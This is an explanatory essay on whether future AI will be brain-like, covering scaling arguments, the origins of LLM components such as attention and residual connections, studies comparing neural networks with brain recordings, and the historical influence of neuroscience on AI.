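Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a prominent proponent of this position. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he describes "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He argued there that clever new techniques matter much less than the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He says reinforcement learning now scales as text prediction did, with scores on mathematics contests rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data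 center" within ten years.

New techniques have probably mattered more than Amodei's hypothesis suggests. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of language-modelling performance about every eight months since 2012. Their estimate is evidence against the view that only scale matters, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that the improvements needn't come from the brain.

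Amodei concedes that models' need for data is puzzling, since they train on trillions of words, far more than any person hears. He guesses that this doesn't matter because pretraining partly replaces evolution, which gives people a structured brain at birth, while a model starts from random weights. This explanation conflicts with Byrnes's theory that the cortex learns from scratch. If Byrnes is right, evolution supplied little of what a person knows, and people must need less data for another reason, such as a better learning algorithm or drives that direct them to useful experience.

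Patel also objected that companies now build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet, and that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need them. Amodei replied that the aim is to train models on a broad range of tasks, not to cover every skill. GPT-1, which trained mostly on fiction, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and GPT-2 did much better after training on a wide range of web pages. He expects broader training to improve generalisation in reinforcement learning too.

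Other leaders in the field are less sure. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as giving roughly even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to study new architectures. Neither fact shows that AI needs neuroscience, since any missing ideas could come from anywhere.

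It is also debatable whether LLMs are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), Anna Rogers notes that a chess program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, but somebody has to write the text that an LLM learns from. She concludes that scaling has increased AI's dependence on human knowledge. If that is right, the success of LLMs is weaker evidence that computation alone will keep improving AI. But this dependence on human knowledge doesn't support the case for neuroscience, because LLMs rely on what people have written, not on research into how brains work.

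### Where the parts of an LLM came from

The premise that today's recipe owes little to neuroscience is easier to check, because the inventors of each component usually explained why they introduced it.

| Component | Inventors' reason for introducing it | Role of research on brains or minds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word vectors: lists of numbers that stand for words | To apply what a model learns about one word to similar words | Indirect, through network models of the mind |
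| Attention: each position in a text draws information from the others | To translate long sentences, and later to train faster | An analogy with human attention |
| Residual connections: a layer's input is added to its output | To make very deep networks trainable | None |
| Layer normalisation: keeps a layer's values in a steady range | To shorten training | None directly, though an earlier method imitated neurons |
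| Mixture of experts: only a few of many subnetworks handle each input | To separate unlike tasks, and later to enlarge networks cheaply | Some in 1991, none in the 2017 version |
| Next-token training: prediction of the next word fragment | To measure and model the statistics of language | Little |
| Human-preference training: reward based on people's judgements | To teach goals that people can recognise but can't write down | Some, through theories of choice |
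| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | To reward answers that a computer can verify | Only through reinforcement learning itself |

Residual connections are a clear case of pure engineering. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found in 2015 that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one even on the images it had trained on. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training failed to find that solution. The researchers therefore made each block of layers compute x + f(x) instead of f(x), so that a block passes its input on unchanged when f(x) is zero.

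Word vectors have a more mixed history. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used them to help a language model handle word sequences it had never seen. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, the model can apply what it learns from a sentence about one to the other. The underlying idea of representing a concept across many units came from Geoffrey Hinton and other connectionists, who used networks of neuron-like units to model the mind, so brain research contributed indirectly.

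Earlier forms of normalisation and mixture of experts had closer links to the brain than later ones. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, used a form of normalisation that imitated inhibition between neurons. But Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton developed layer normalisation in 2016 from a different method, which two Google engineers had devised to speed up training. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 to stop different tasks from interfering with each other, and they modelled one of their early tests on the brain's separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. Shazeer and colleagues revived the method in 2017 to add more weights without a matching increase in computation.

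Next-token training goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated the predictability of English around 1950 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Engineers later used next-word probabilities to help speech recognisers choose between similar-sounding phrases. They already had this method when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict words in 1990 to study how people might learn grammar.

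Human-preference training borrowed from psychology as well as statistics. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or game and asked which behaviour was better. They then trained a network to assign each clip a reward r, so that the probability of someone preferring clip A to clip B was

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Statisticians had used it since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons, and psychologists had a similar rule for human choices. The formula describes what people choose without modeling their neurons.

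According to Transformer, much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from the newest component, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Research on animals contributed to reinforcement learning itself, but not to the choice of these tasks.

The premise holds up fairly well for what engineers have added to the basic neural network. No finding about neurons supplied the present design of any of the eight components, though several have some background in research on the mind. But published papers give the reasons that justify a method, which may differ from what first suggested it. Companies also no longer publish full details of their strongest models, so those models may have components with other origins.

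### Why "attention" is a misleading name

Of deep learning's components, attention sounds the most like psychology. In 2014 a typical neural translation system used one network to compress the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that such a list couldn't hold a long sentence. They kept a separate list for every source word, and the second network took a new weighted average of those lists for each word of the translation. Their system scored 26.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 17.8 for a similar system without the change, and its quality didn't fall on sentences of 50 words or more. They called the method a soft search and used the word "attention" as an intuitive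 description of the equations.

Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the weighted average and removed the recurrent network around it, which had read the text one word at a time. In their design, the transformer, each position in the text produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares each query with every key to get a set of scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

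Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired", suppose the scaled scores for "it" are 2 for "dog", 1 for "ball" and 0 for "dropped", ignoring the other words. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network's new representation of "it" draws mainly on "dog".

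Vaswani and colleagues justified this design on computational grounds. A recurrent network needs a thousand successive steps to read a thousand words, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which suits graphics processors. Information also has a shorter path between distant words, which makes long-range connections easier to learn. They divided by √d to stop large scores from making the slopes used in training too small. None of this came from the brain, and removing recurrence made the wiring less like the cortex, where activity circulates.

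The name "attention" is misleading because human attention is selective. Someone who follows one conversation at a party misses most of the others. In a transformer, every position can draw on all the positions available to it, and the original design did this with eight different sets of weights in each attention layer. The operation is closer to a database lookup that returns a blend of all the entries, weighted by how well each one matches the query.

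There is a reasonable case that attention has psychological origins. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, where the eyes move back and forth between the original and the translation, and that Bengio suggested the name late in the writing of their paper. A few months before that paper, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had also built a network that examined an image through a series of small glimpses, modelled on human eye movements. Observations of how people look at things therefore helped suggest the first version of attention, but they did not supply the equations and had little to do with the parallel processing that made the transformer so successful.

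Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe transformer attention as mirroring processes in the brain. The two could be similar even if nobody copied attention from the brain.

### Would someone have found a better method already?

If a far better method than LLMs existed, one might expect someone to have found it already, because it would be worth so much money. Byrnes, who associates this argument with Christiano, offers suitcase wheels, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 as counterexamples, since they were profitable ideas that people could have had years earlier. He also points out that researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

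The Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes used as an example, has since been proved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The problem had been open for 167 years, so Byrnes was right that an answer can exist and still go unfound for a long time despite the fame and money on offer. The proof gives less support to his suggestion that such answers may be simple, because it runs to 17 million lines of code, though a proof written for a computer can be much longer than the ideas in it.

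The argument against Byrnes is more persuasive about partial versions of the better method. An inefficient or incomplete form of the brain's algorithm should appear before the finished one, and developers could combine it with LLMs as soon as it was useful, so progress would look gradual. Byrnes expects early versions to look like toys until researchers have the last pieces, so he wouldn't expect much warning.

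Researchers may not have been able to afford the experiments until recently, but Byrnes can't rely on that explanation. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in thirty years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. An H100 chip runs at about the same speed, so that much computation would cost about $550,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. It cost far more a decade ago. But Byrnes estimates that training an AGI would take only about 2 × 10²² operations, and DeepMind used more than that in 2017 on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go. If his estimate is right, large laboratories have had enough computation for nearly a decade, so the algorithm itself must be very hard to find.

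He mainly replies that the cortex is proof that a better algorithm exists. He adds that existing scaling laws can't rule one out, since Kaplan and colleagues found different curves for transformers and for an older kind of recurrent network. Critics answer that several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, roughly match transformers without clearly surpassing them, which they take to suggest that architecture is no longer the bottleneck. But developers train all these designs by backpropagation to predict text, so the comparison is little evidence about a different way of learning.

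### Will AI find it first?

Some people who expect a new method also expect LLMs to discover it. Marblestone told Transformer that scaling needn't solve continual learning directly, because a sufficiently capable model "might invent a way" to do so. He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks LLMs will have trouble going beyond the current paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

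Byrnes replies by comparing LLMs to search engines, but the Riemann proof suggests that this comparison now understates LLMs, since search engines don't contribute ideas to a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A new learning algorithm can be harder to test, though, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while a promising algorithm may need expensive training before anyone can tell whether it works.

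The blogger Scott Alexander argues that a new method wouldn't much delay AGI even if LLMs turned out to need one. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If t years have passed since the last big advance, the chance that the next one takes more than x further years is

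t / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three further years for an equally important advance was 9/12, or 75%. That left a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, taking 2010 as its start, the chance would reach 25% after about five years. This rule uses only the age of the last advance, so it gives a rough starting estimate. It applies to any new method, whether or not it resembles the brain.

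Alexander expects laboratories to try new methods seriously only when scaling stalls, and he thinks progress would then continue from wherever LLMs had stopped. The transformer's debut fits this view. It raised the best English-to-German translation score by only about 2 BLEU points, to 28.4, with less training computation, and its larger effects came with scale. Byrnes expects a more abrupt change, because he thinks the brain's algorithm needs far less computation than LLMs do.

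His second reply doesn't depend on who makes the discovery. If LLMs invent a successor that learns and forms goals differently, people will still have to make that successor safe. He regards the period before it arrives as the lesser problem, and one that most alignment researchers are already working on.

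## The case that engineered networks and brains arrive at similar solutions

Byrnes and the proponents of scaling mostly treat brain-like AI and the descendants of LLMs as rivals. Other researchers think that ordinary engineering may itself lead to something like a brain. Engineers and evolution have faced many of the same problems, such as recognising objects and predicting what will happen next. If those problems have only a few good solutions, engineers may find the ones that evolution found, even without drawing on neuroscience. Biologists call this convergence and know of many cases, such as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolving eyes with a lens and a retina.

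### A modest version and a bold one

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman doubts that AI researchers get many inventions from the brain, and suggests that they look for convergence instead. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, he considers that a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. A match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, but it can help researchers choose between candidates when benchmarks don't show which is better. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick of DeepMind had made much the same suggestion in *AI and Neuroscience* (2017), though they also expected neuroscience to become an indispensable source of new ideas.

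An algorithm's resemblance to the brain is weaker evidence that it is worth pursuing if bad algorithms often resemble the brain too. Suppose 60% of the algorithms worth pursuing would show a certain resemblance, and 20% of the rest would. Finding the resemblance then triples the odds that an algorithm is worth pursuing. If 50% of the rest would show it, the odds rise by only a fifth.

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, goes much further in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a post from the time of GPT-4, writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He reasons that the cortex and an LLM are both very large networks that learn mainly without labelled examples, and that such networks had almost solved perception and language. He expects that a mostly linear formula could translate between the internal states of brains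 and those of deep networks. He adds that nobody has built an artificial version of the subcortex, the structures beneath the cortex, but he doubts that machines need one for most intellectual work.

Millidge labels the post speculative and gives the comparison only a few sentences, but it directly contradicts Byrnes, who thinks the cortex's learning algorithm has not been discovered. Brain recordings should help decide between the two views.

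### How researchers score a match

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used a typical procedure for comparing a network with the visual system:

1. They took recordings of how sites in a monkey's visual cortex responded to 2,560 images.
2. They gave the same images to the network and noted the activity of the units in one of its layers.
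3. For each site, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the site's response from the units' activity, using 90% of the images.
4. They used the formula to predict the responses to the remaining 10%, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. They did this ten times with different divisions of the images.
5. They divided the result by the highest value that any model could reach.

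The last step is necessary because a neuron's response varies even when an animal sees the same image again. If this noise limits the correlation to 0.6 and a network achieves 0.3, its score is 0.5. In language studies, volunteers listen to stories or read sentences while a scanner records their brain activity. Researchers often base the noise ceiling on how well other volunteers' activity predicts a given person's.

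A high score means that the network represents much of the information needed to predict the brain's response, but the two may process that information differently. The readings of a mercury thermometer and an electronic one predict each other almost perfectly, although the instruments work on different principles. The score is even less direct evidence about learning, since different learning algorithms can produce similar representations. A network trained by backpropagation could match the visual cortex closely even if the cortex learns by a different rule.

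### Matches in vision and language

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014). *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* compared a large set of candidate networks with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps animals recognise objects. Networks that were better at sorting objects into categories were also better at predicting IT responses. One network matched people on a range of recognition tasks, and its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in IT, although it had not been trained on any brain data. Its middle layers were good predictors of responses in V4, an earlier visual area.

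The layout of the networks came from the visual cortex, so the convergence wasn't wholly independent. Daniel Bear, a member of Yamins's laboratory, makes this point in Stanford News' *Deep learning comes full circle*, but still finds it remarkable how closely the networks match the brain.

Transformers are a better test, since they have much less of the cortex's layout built in. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 vision networks of several designs. Networks that were more fully convolutional matched brain activity well even before training. Transformers started with lower scores and needed more data, but eventually reached similar ones. So the task and the images probably account for much of the match, and engineers don't need to copy the cortex's layout to get it.

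*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to language. It compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. The strongest transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, while performance on other language tests showed no such relationship. The researchers concluded that prediction also shapes how the brain understands language.

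### Matches in reward learning

Distributional reinforcement learning offers a more specific comparison. An ordinary reinforcement learner keeps one estimate V of the reward to expect. After receiving a reward r, it moves V a little towards r. A distributional learner keeps many estimates. In the version that researchers compared with the brain, each estimate reacts differently to good and bad surprises:

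V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if r is above V

V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if r is below V

Suppose a lever gives either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. An estimate settles where its upward and downward adjustments balance. If α⁺ and α⁻ are equal, it settles around 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the estimate is optimistic and settles around 7.5. If α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles around 2.5. A lever that always gives 5 drops would bring all three estimates to 5. The three estimates together can therefore distinguish a gamble from a certain reward with the same average, which the average alone can't do.

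Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this arrangement in mice. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. If they all worked from one estimate, every neuron would switch from firing less to firing more at the same reward size. Instead, the neurons switched at different sizes, called reversal points. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, neurons with higher reversal points also gave more weight to better-than-expected rewards than to worse-than-expected ones, as the theory requires, and researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. A later study of primates, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found similar patterns in single neurons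 of the cortex.

This result is better evidence of convergence than a general correlation, because the theory predicted a relationship between two properties of the same neuron. But reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on animals, so engineers took only the last step independently. Some of the engineers who developed the distributional method also worked on the mouse study and knew what pattern to look for. The match is also evidence only about how the brain predicts reward, not about what it finds rewarding, which innate drives determine.

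### Whether better AI is still becoming more like the brain

For years, vision networks came to resemble the brain more closely as they improved, but this trend has stopped. If shared problems make AI resemble the brain, one might expect it to have continued. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks became better at predicting IT responses until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in those responses. As accuracy rose further, the match got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

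Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of images that helped them recognise objects. The most accurate networks relied more on other features, such as background textures and watermarks. Training networks to use the features that people had marked improved their match with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, so deep networks are capable of a closer match.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau instead of a fall, in networks that they had trained under controlled conditions. They fitted one curve to how well the networks predicted brain activity and another to how far they confused the same objects as primates do:

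brain activity: 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16

behaviour: 1 − 1.4C^−0.06

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. On these curves, going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations raises the behavioural score from about 0.30 to 0.47. The score for brain activity rises only from 0.39 to 0.44 and never exceeds 0.48, however much computation is used. Networks can therefore come to make mistakes more like those of primates without their internal activity becoming similarly closer to brain activity.

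The results from vision weaken the case that transformative AI will become brain-like through convergence, since transformative AI will presumably exceed human ability at many tasks. A supporter could answer that the visual cortex evolved to help animals see and act on moving scenes, not to label photographs from the internet. That is reasonable, but it limits the argument for convergence to AI whose training resembles an animal's life, and an LLM's training mostly doesn't.

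Whether larger language models match the brain better depends on how researchers measure the match. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes one study in which each doubling of a model's size improved the match by about the same amount. But a larger model also represents each word with a longer list of numbers, which gives the linear formula more inputs for predicting brain activity. When another study in the review accounted for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

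Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that larger language models predicted brain activity better only up to a point. Models with 3 billion weights predicted scans of nine people listening to stories about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. In one family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score, 0.07 above that of the smallest. The largest model tested was small by the standards of 2026, so the leading LLMs could behave differently. Oota and colleagues also compressed the models, which damaged their handling of grammar and of connections between sentences but in most cases hardly changed the match with the brain, so the score evidently doesn't measure some of what makes a language model good at language.

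The plateau may partly reflect which areas of the brain researchers compare. In people, the areas that process language are largely separate from those that do mathematics or plan. An LLM could therefore get better at reasoning without becoming more like the language areas, even if its reasoning resembles activity elsewhere in the brain. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* in January 2026, Badr AlKhamissi, who studies these comparisons at the Swiss university EPFL, said the similarity was "getting better — probably".

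### Matches without a shared mechanism

Networks with quite different internal organisation can predict the same brain data. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of four human visual areas. Neuroscientists usually describe these areas as a hierarchy, in which later areas process the output of earlier ones. One of the networks, which had a separate branch for each area, predicted the scans accurately without learning such a hierarchy. Accurate prediction therefore can't by itself show that a network processes images in the same stages as the brain.

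Language models have a similar problem. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity in much the same brain regions in all three languages. But deeper layers did not systematically match later stages of processing in the cortex. Word representations that took account of context also didn't consistently predict activity better than fixed word vectors, even though building representations from context is the main thing a transformer adds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the match mostly reflects word meanings, which brains and models both have to represent. They mainly used versions of BERT, which is older and smaller than today's LLMs.

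*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) challenges the idea that brains and language models match because both predict the next word. The layers of a language model that best predicted upcoming words were not the ones that best predicted brain activity. The match may instead arise because learning to predict words is a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including the brain's.

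Some high scores have an even simpler explanation. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the three sets of brain recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Brain activity changes gradually, so recordings from neighbouring moments look alike. If researchers assign moments at random to the fitting and testing sets, a formula can score well just from how close together the moments are. A feature that contained only this information outperformed the language models. The study also found that untrained transformers, which had scored surprisingly well, predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage explained.

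Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. To pass, a model had to beat controls such as random features and time-shifted copies of its own features, and also meet several other conditions. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed, although the method did detect similarities between repeated recordings from human brains. This is weaker evidence against a resemblance than it seems, because the models' predictions correlated positively with brain activity in only 35 of the 414 basic tests, even before the controls were applied. One set of recordings supplied 378 of the 414 tests. Jia's study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the controls, but it can't rule out a resemblance that better data would reveal.

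### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in rats in 2005, became a prominent test of convergence. As a rat crosses an open floor, a grid cell fires at regularly spaced points that form a triangular grid. These cells seem to help animals keep track of where they are.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to track position in a simulated enclosure. The network received the speed and direction of a simulated rat's movements and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which fire near particular locations, and head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like activity patterns. The researchers then gave these representations to a simulated agent, which learned to take shortcuts. It seemed that any system that learned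 to navigate well might develop grid cells.

In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the idea that training a network to navigate is enough to produce grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but only a small minority developed grid-like units. The patterns depended heavily on the design of the simulated place cells that the networks had to predict. Grids appeared most reliably when these cells had a surrounding zone of inhibition, which real place cells aren't known to have. The spacing of the grid also depended on the size chosen for the place cells.

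Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that they already had a mathematical theory of which settings produce grid cells, and that many of the networks in the survey used settings that shouldn't produce them under that theory. The theory gives researchers a way to explain the grid cells, but it also means that training a network to track position isn't enough to produce them. If researchers try many settings and report only those that produce brain-like networks, a match is only weak evidence that the brain and the network found the same solution. The important number for Gershman's heuristic is how many equally good networks fail to match the brain, and papers that report a match rarely include it.

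### If convergence is real

These results support convergence in some of what networks learn, especially in vision, where several designs reach similar scores. They give little support to Millidge's stronger claim about the cortex, because nearly all of them come from comparing representations, and different algorithms can produce similar representations.

If Millidge is nevertheless right, the first two positions become harder to tell apart. Byrnes counts reinvented algorithms as brain-like, and his rough test is whether a system uses actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Developers might approach that design by extending an LLM. The LLM could predict the results of possible actions, a planning procedure could compare them, and a learned critic could estimate the reward. If the weights also kept changing during use, the system might qualify as brain-like AGI, even if its builders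 thought of it as an improved LLM. Byrnes's forecast that AGI will be brain-like and the forecast that deep learning needs no more help from neuroscience could then both come true with the same system.

People would probably disagree about whether such a machine qualified. In a discussion of the post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a reader suggested that an LLM could learn continually by leaving itself notes, such as where to look the next time it met a certain kind of bug. The author replied that this wasn't "real" continual learning. Under a strict definition of brain-like learning, new knowledge has to change the network itself. Under a looser one, any system that improves with experience might count.

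Byrnes also predicts that progress will be abrupt and require only modest hardware. A machine that met his definition but developed gradually from LLMs and needed as much computation as they do would contradict both predictions.

Convergence also gives little reason to expect human-like motives. Evolution shaped hunger, pain and social instincts because they helped animals survive and reproduce, whereas developers choose rewards that make a system useful. These are different problems, so they needn't have similar solutions. Millidge is more hopeful, and writes that AI systems represent moral values the same way people do. But a system can represent a value without being motivated by it, just as a swindler may understand honesty well and use that understanding to deceive people.

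## Which ideas from brain research changed AI

Researchers who agree on the dates and the papers still disagree about how much brain research has influenced AI. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning to neuroscience, and think recent AI has borrowed more from it than AI researchers acknowledge. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and use this history to argue for more investment in research combining the two fields. Gershman (2024) reviewed much of the same history and concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, while ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction".

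Part of the disagreement is over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in the widest possible sense, which includes psychology. The definition affects what the record can predict, because the success of a method that came from watching how animals behave gives little reason to expect further advances from mapping their brain circuits.

The rest of the disagreement is about cause. A method can resemble the brain, and its inventors can mention the brain, even if brain research made no difference to it. A strong claim of influence needs a yes to four questions:

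1. Did the finding about the brain come before the method?
2. Did the inventors know of the finding and use it?
3. Is the detail they copied part of the reason the method works?
4. Without the finding, would the method have come much later, or never?

If other people reached a method by another route, or engineers had an ordinary reason to try it, that is some evidence that AI researchers would have found it without neuroscience, though nobody can rerun history to check. Defenders of neuroscience usually cite the artificial neuron, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and experience replay, so these cases should show its influence at its greatest.

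### The artificial neuron and the perceptron

By 1943 physiologists knew that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and that some inputs make it more likely to fire and others less likely. McCulloch and Pitts built their model from these facts and showed that networks of such units could perform logical operations. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1 it computes "or".

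Their units didn't learn. Rosenblatt, a psychologist, added learning with the perceptron, which compares its output y with the correct answer t and changes the weight on each input x:

w ← w + η(t − y)x

Rosenblatt's perceptron changes its connections only when its answer is wrong. Rosenblatt shared Hebb's idea that learning takes place at the connections, but Hebb's rule takes no account of whether the answer is right. Brain research suggested changing the connections, but Rosenblatt had to work out how large the changes should be.

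The adjustable connections and the nonlinear response are a large part of why neural networks work. All-or-none firing, the best-established fact in the original model, was an obstacle to training. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no direction for changing its weights. Researchers had to replace the jump with a gradual response before they could use backpropagation to train networks with many layers.

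AI has made most of its progress with a crude model of the neuron, which suggests that the missing complexity wasn't what held it back. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* calls the neglect of that complexity a mistake, noting that the artificial neuron has hardly changed since 1943, although a real one may be about a hundred times as complex. For his doctorate, Zador studied computation in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, hoping to find what artificial networks lacked. He recalled on Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* that he had concluded dendrites were not the key missing ingredient.

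Single artificial neurons would probably have appeared without neuroscience. A neuron with a smooth output between 0 and 1 is a form of logistic regression, which statisticians developed for their own purposes. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a learning rule very like Rosenblatt's that grew out of work on adaptive filters, although they too called their device a neuron. The idea of connecting many simple units and adjusting them all with one procedure is harder to trace to another source. Thinking about brains gave people a reason to stack regressions on top of one another, which statisticians had no obvious reason to do. This is the clearest case of AI borrowing from neuroscience, though the idea is very general and now about 80 years old.

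Zador and colleagues also trace the design of the modern computer to early efforts to build an artificial brain. Von Neumann described the circuits of EDVAC as idealised neurons, and his 1945 report on the machine has a chapter on how brain-like it was, according to The Transmitter. However, the engineers Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were already planning, for practical reasons, a machine that would hold its program in memory, so the comparison with the brain helped von Neumann describe the computer more than it motivated him to build it.

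### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells" that responded to light in one small region of the visual field, and many responded best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. They later described "complex cells", which responded to the same kind of edge anywhere in a somewhat larger region, and suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

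Kunihiko Fukushima deliberately copied this arrangement in his 1980 neocognitron network. One layer detects small patterns, and the next responds if one of those patterns appears at any of several nearby positions. This pair of layers repeats, so later layers detect larger and more complicated shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits.

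Fukushima also made every detector of the same kind use the same weights, wherever in the image it looks. This is called weight sharing, and it greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. A good example is the Atari-playing program that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described in 2015. Its input is four successive frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Its first layer has 32 kinds of detector, each of which looks at a patch of 8 × 8 pixels in all four frames, or 256 numbers, and repeats at 20 × 20 positions. That makes 12,800 units. The number of weights they need depends on the wiring:

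| Wiring of the first layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit receives the whole input | 12,800 × 28,224 | about 361 million |
| Each unit receives only its own patch | 12,800 × 256 | about 3.3 million |
| Units of the same kind also share weights | 32 × 256 | 8,192 |

Limiting each unit to a small patch does resemble the visual cortex, and it cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 110. Sharing weights between units cuts the number by a further factor of 400, and lets a program that learns to detect a ball in one corner of the screen detect one in any other corner.

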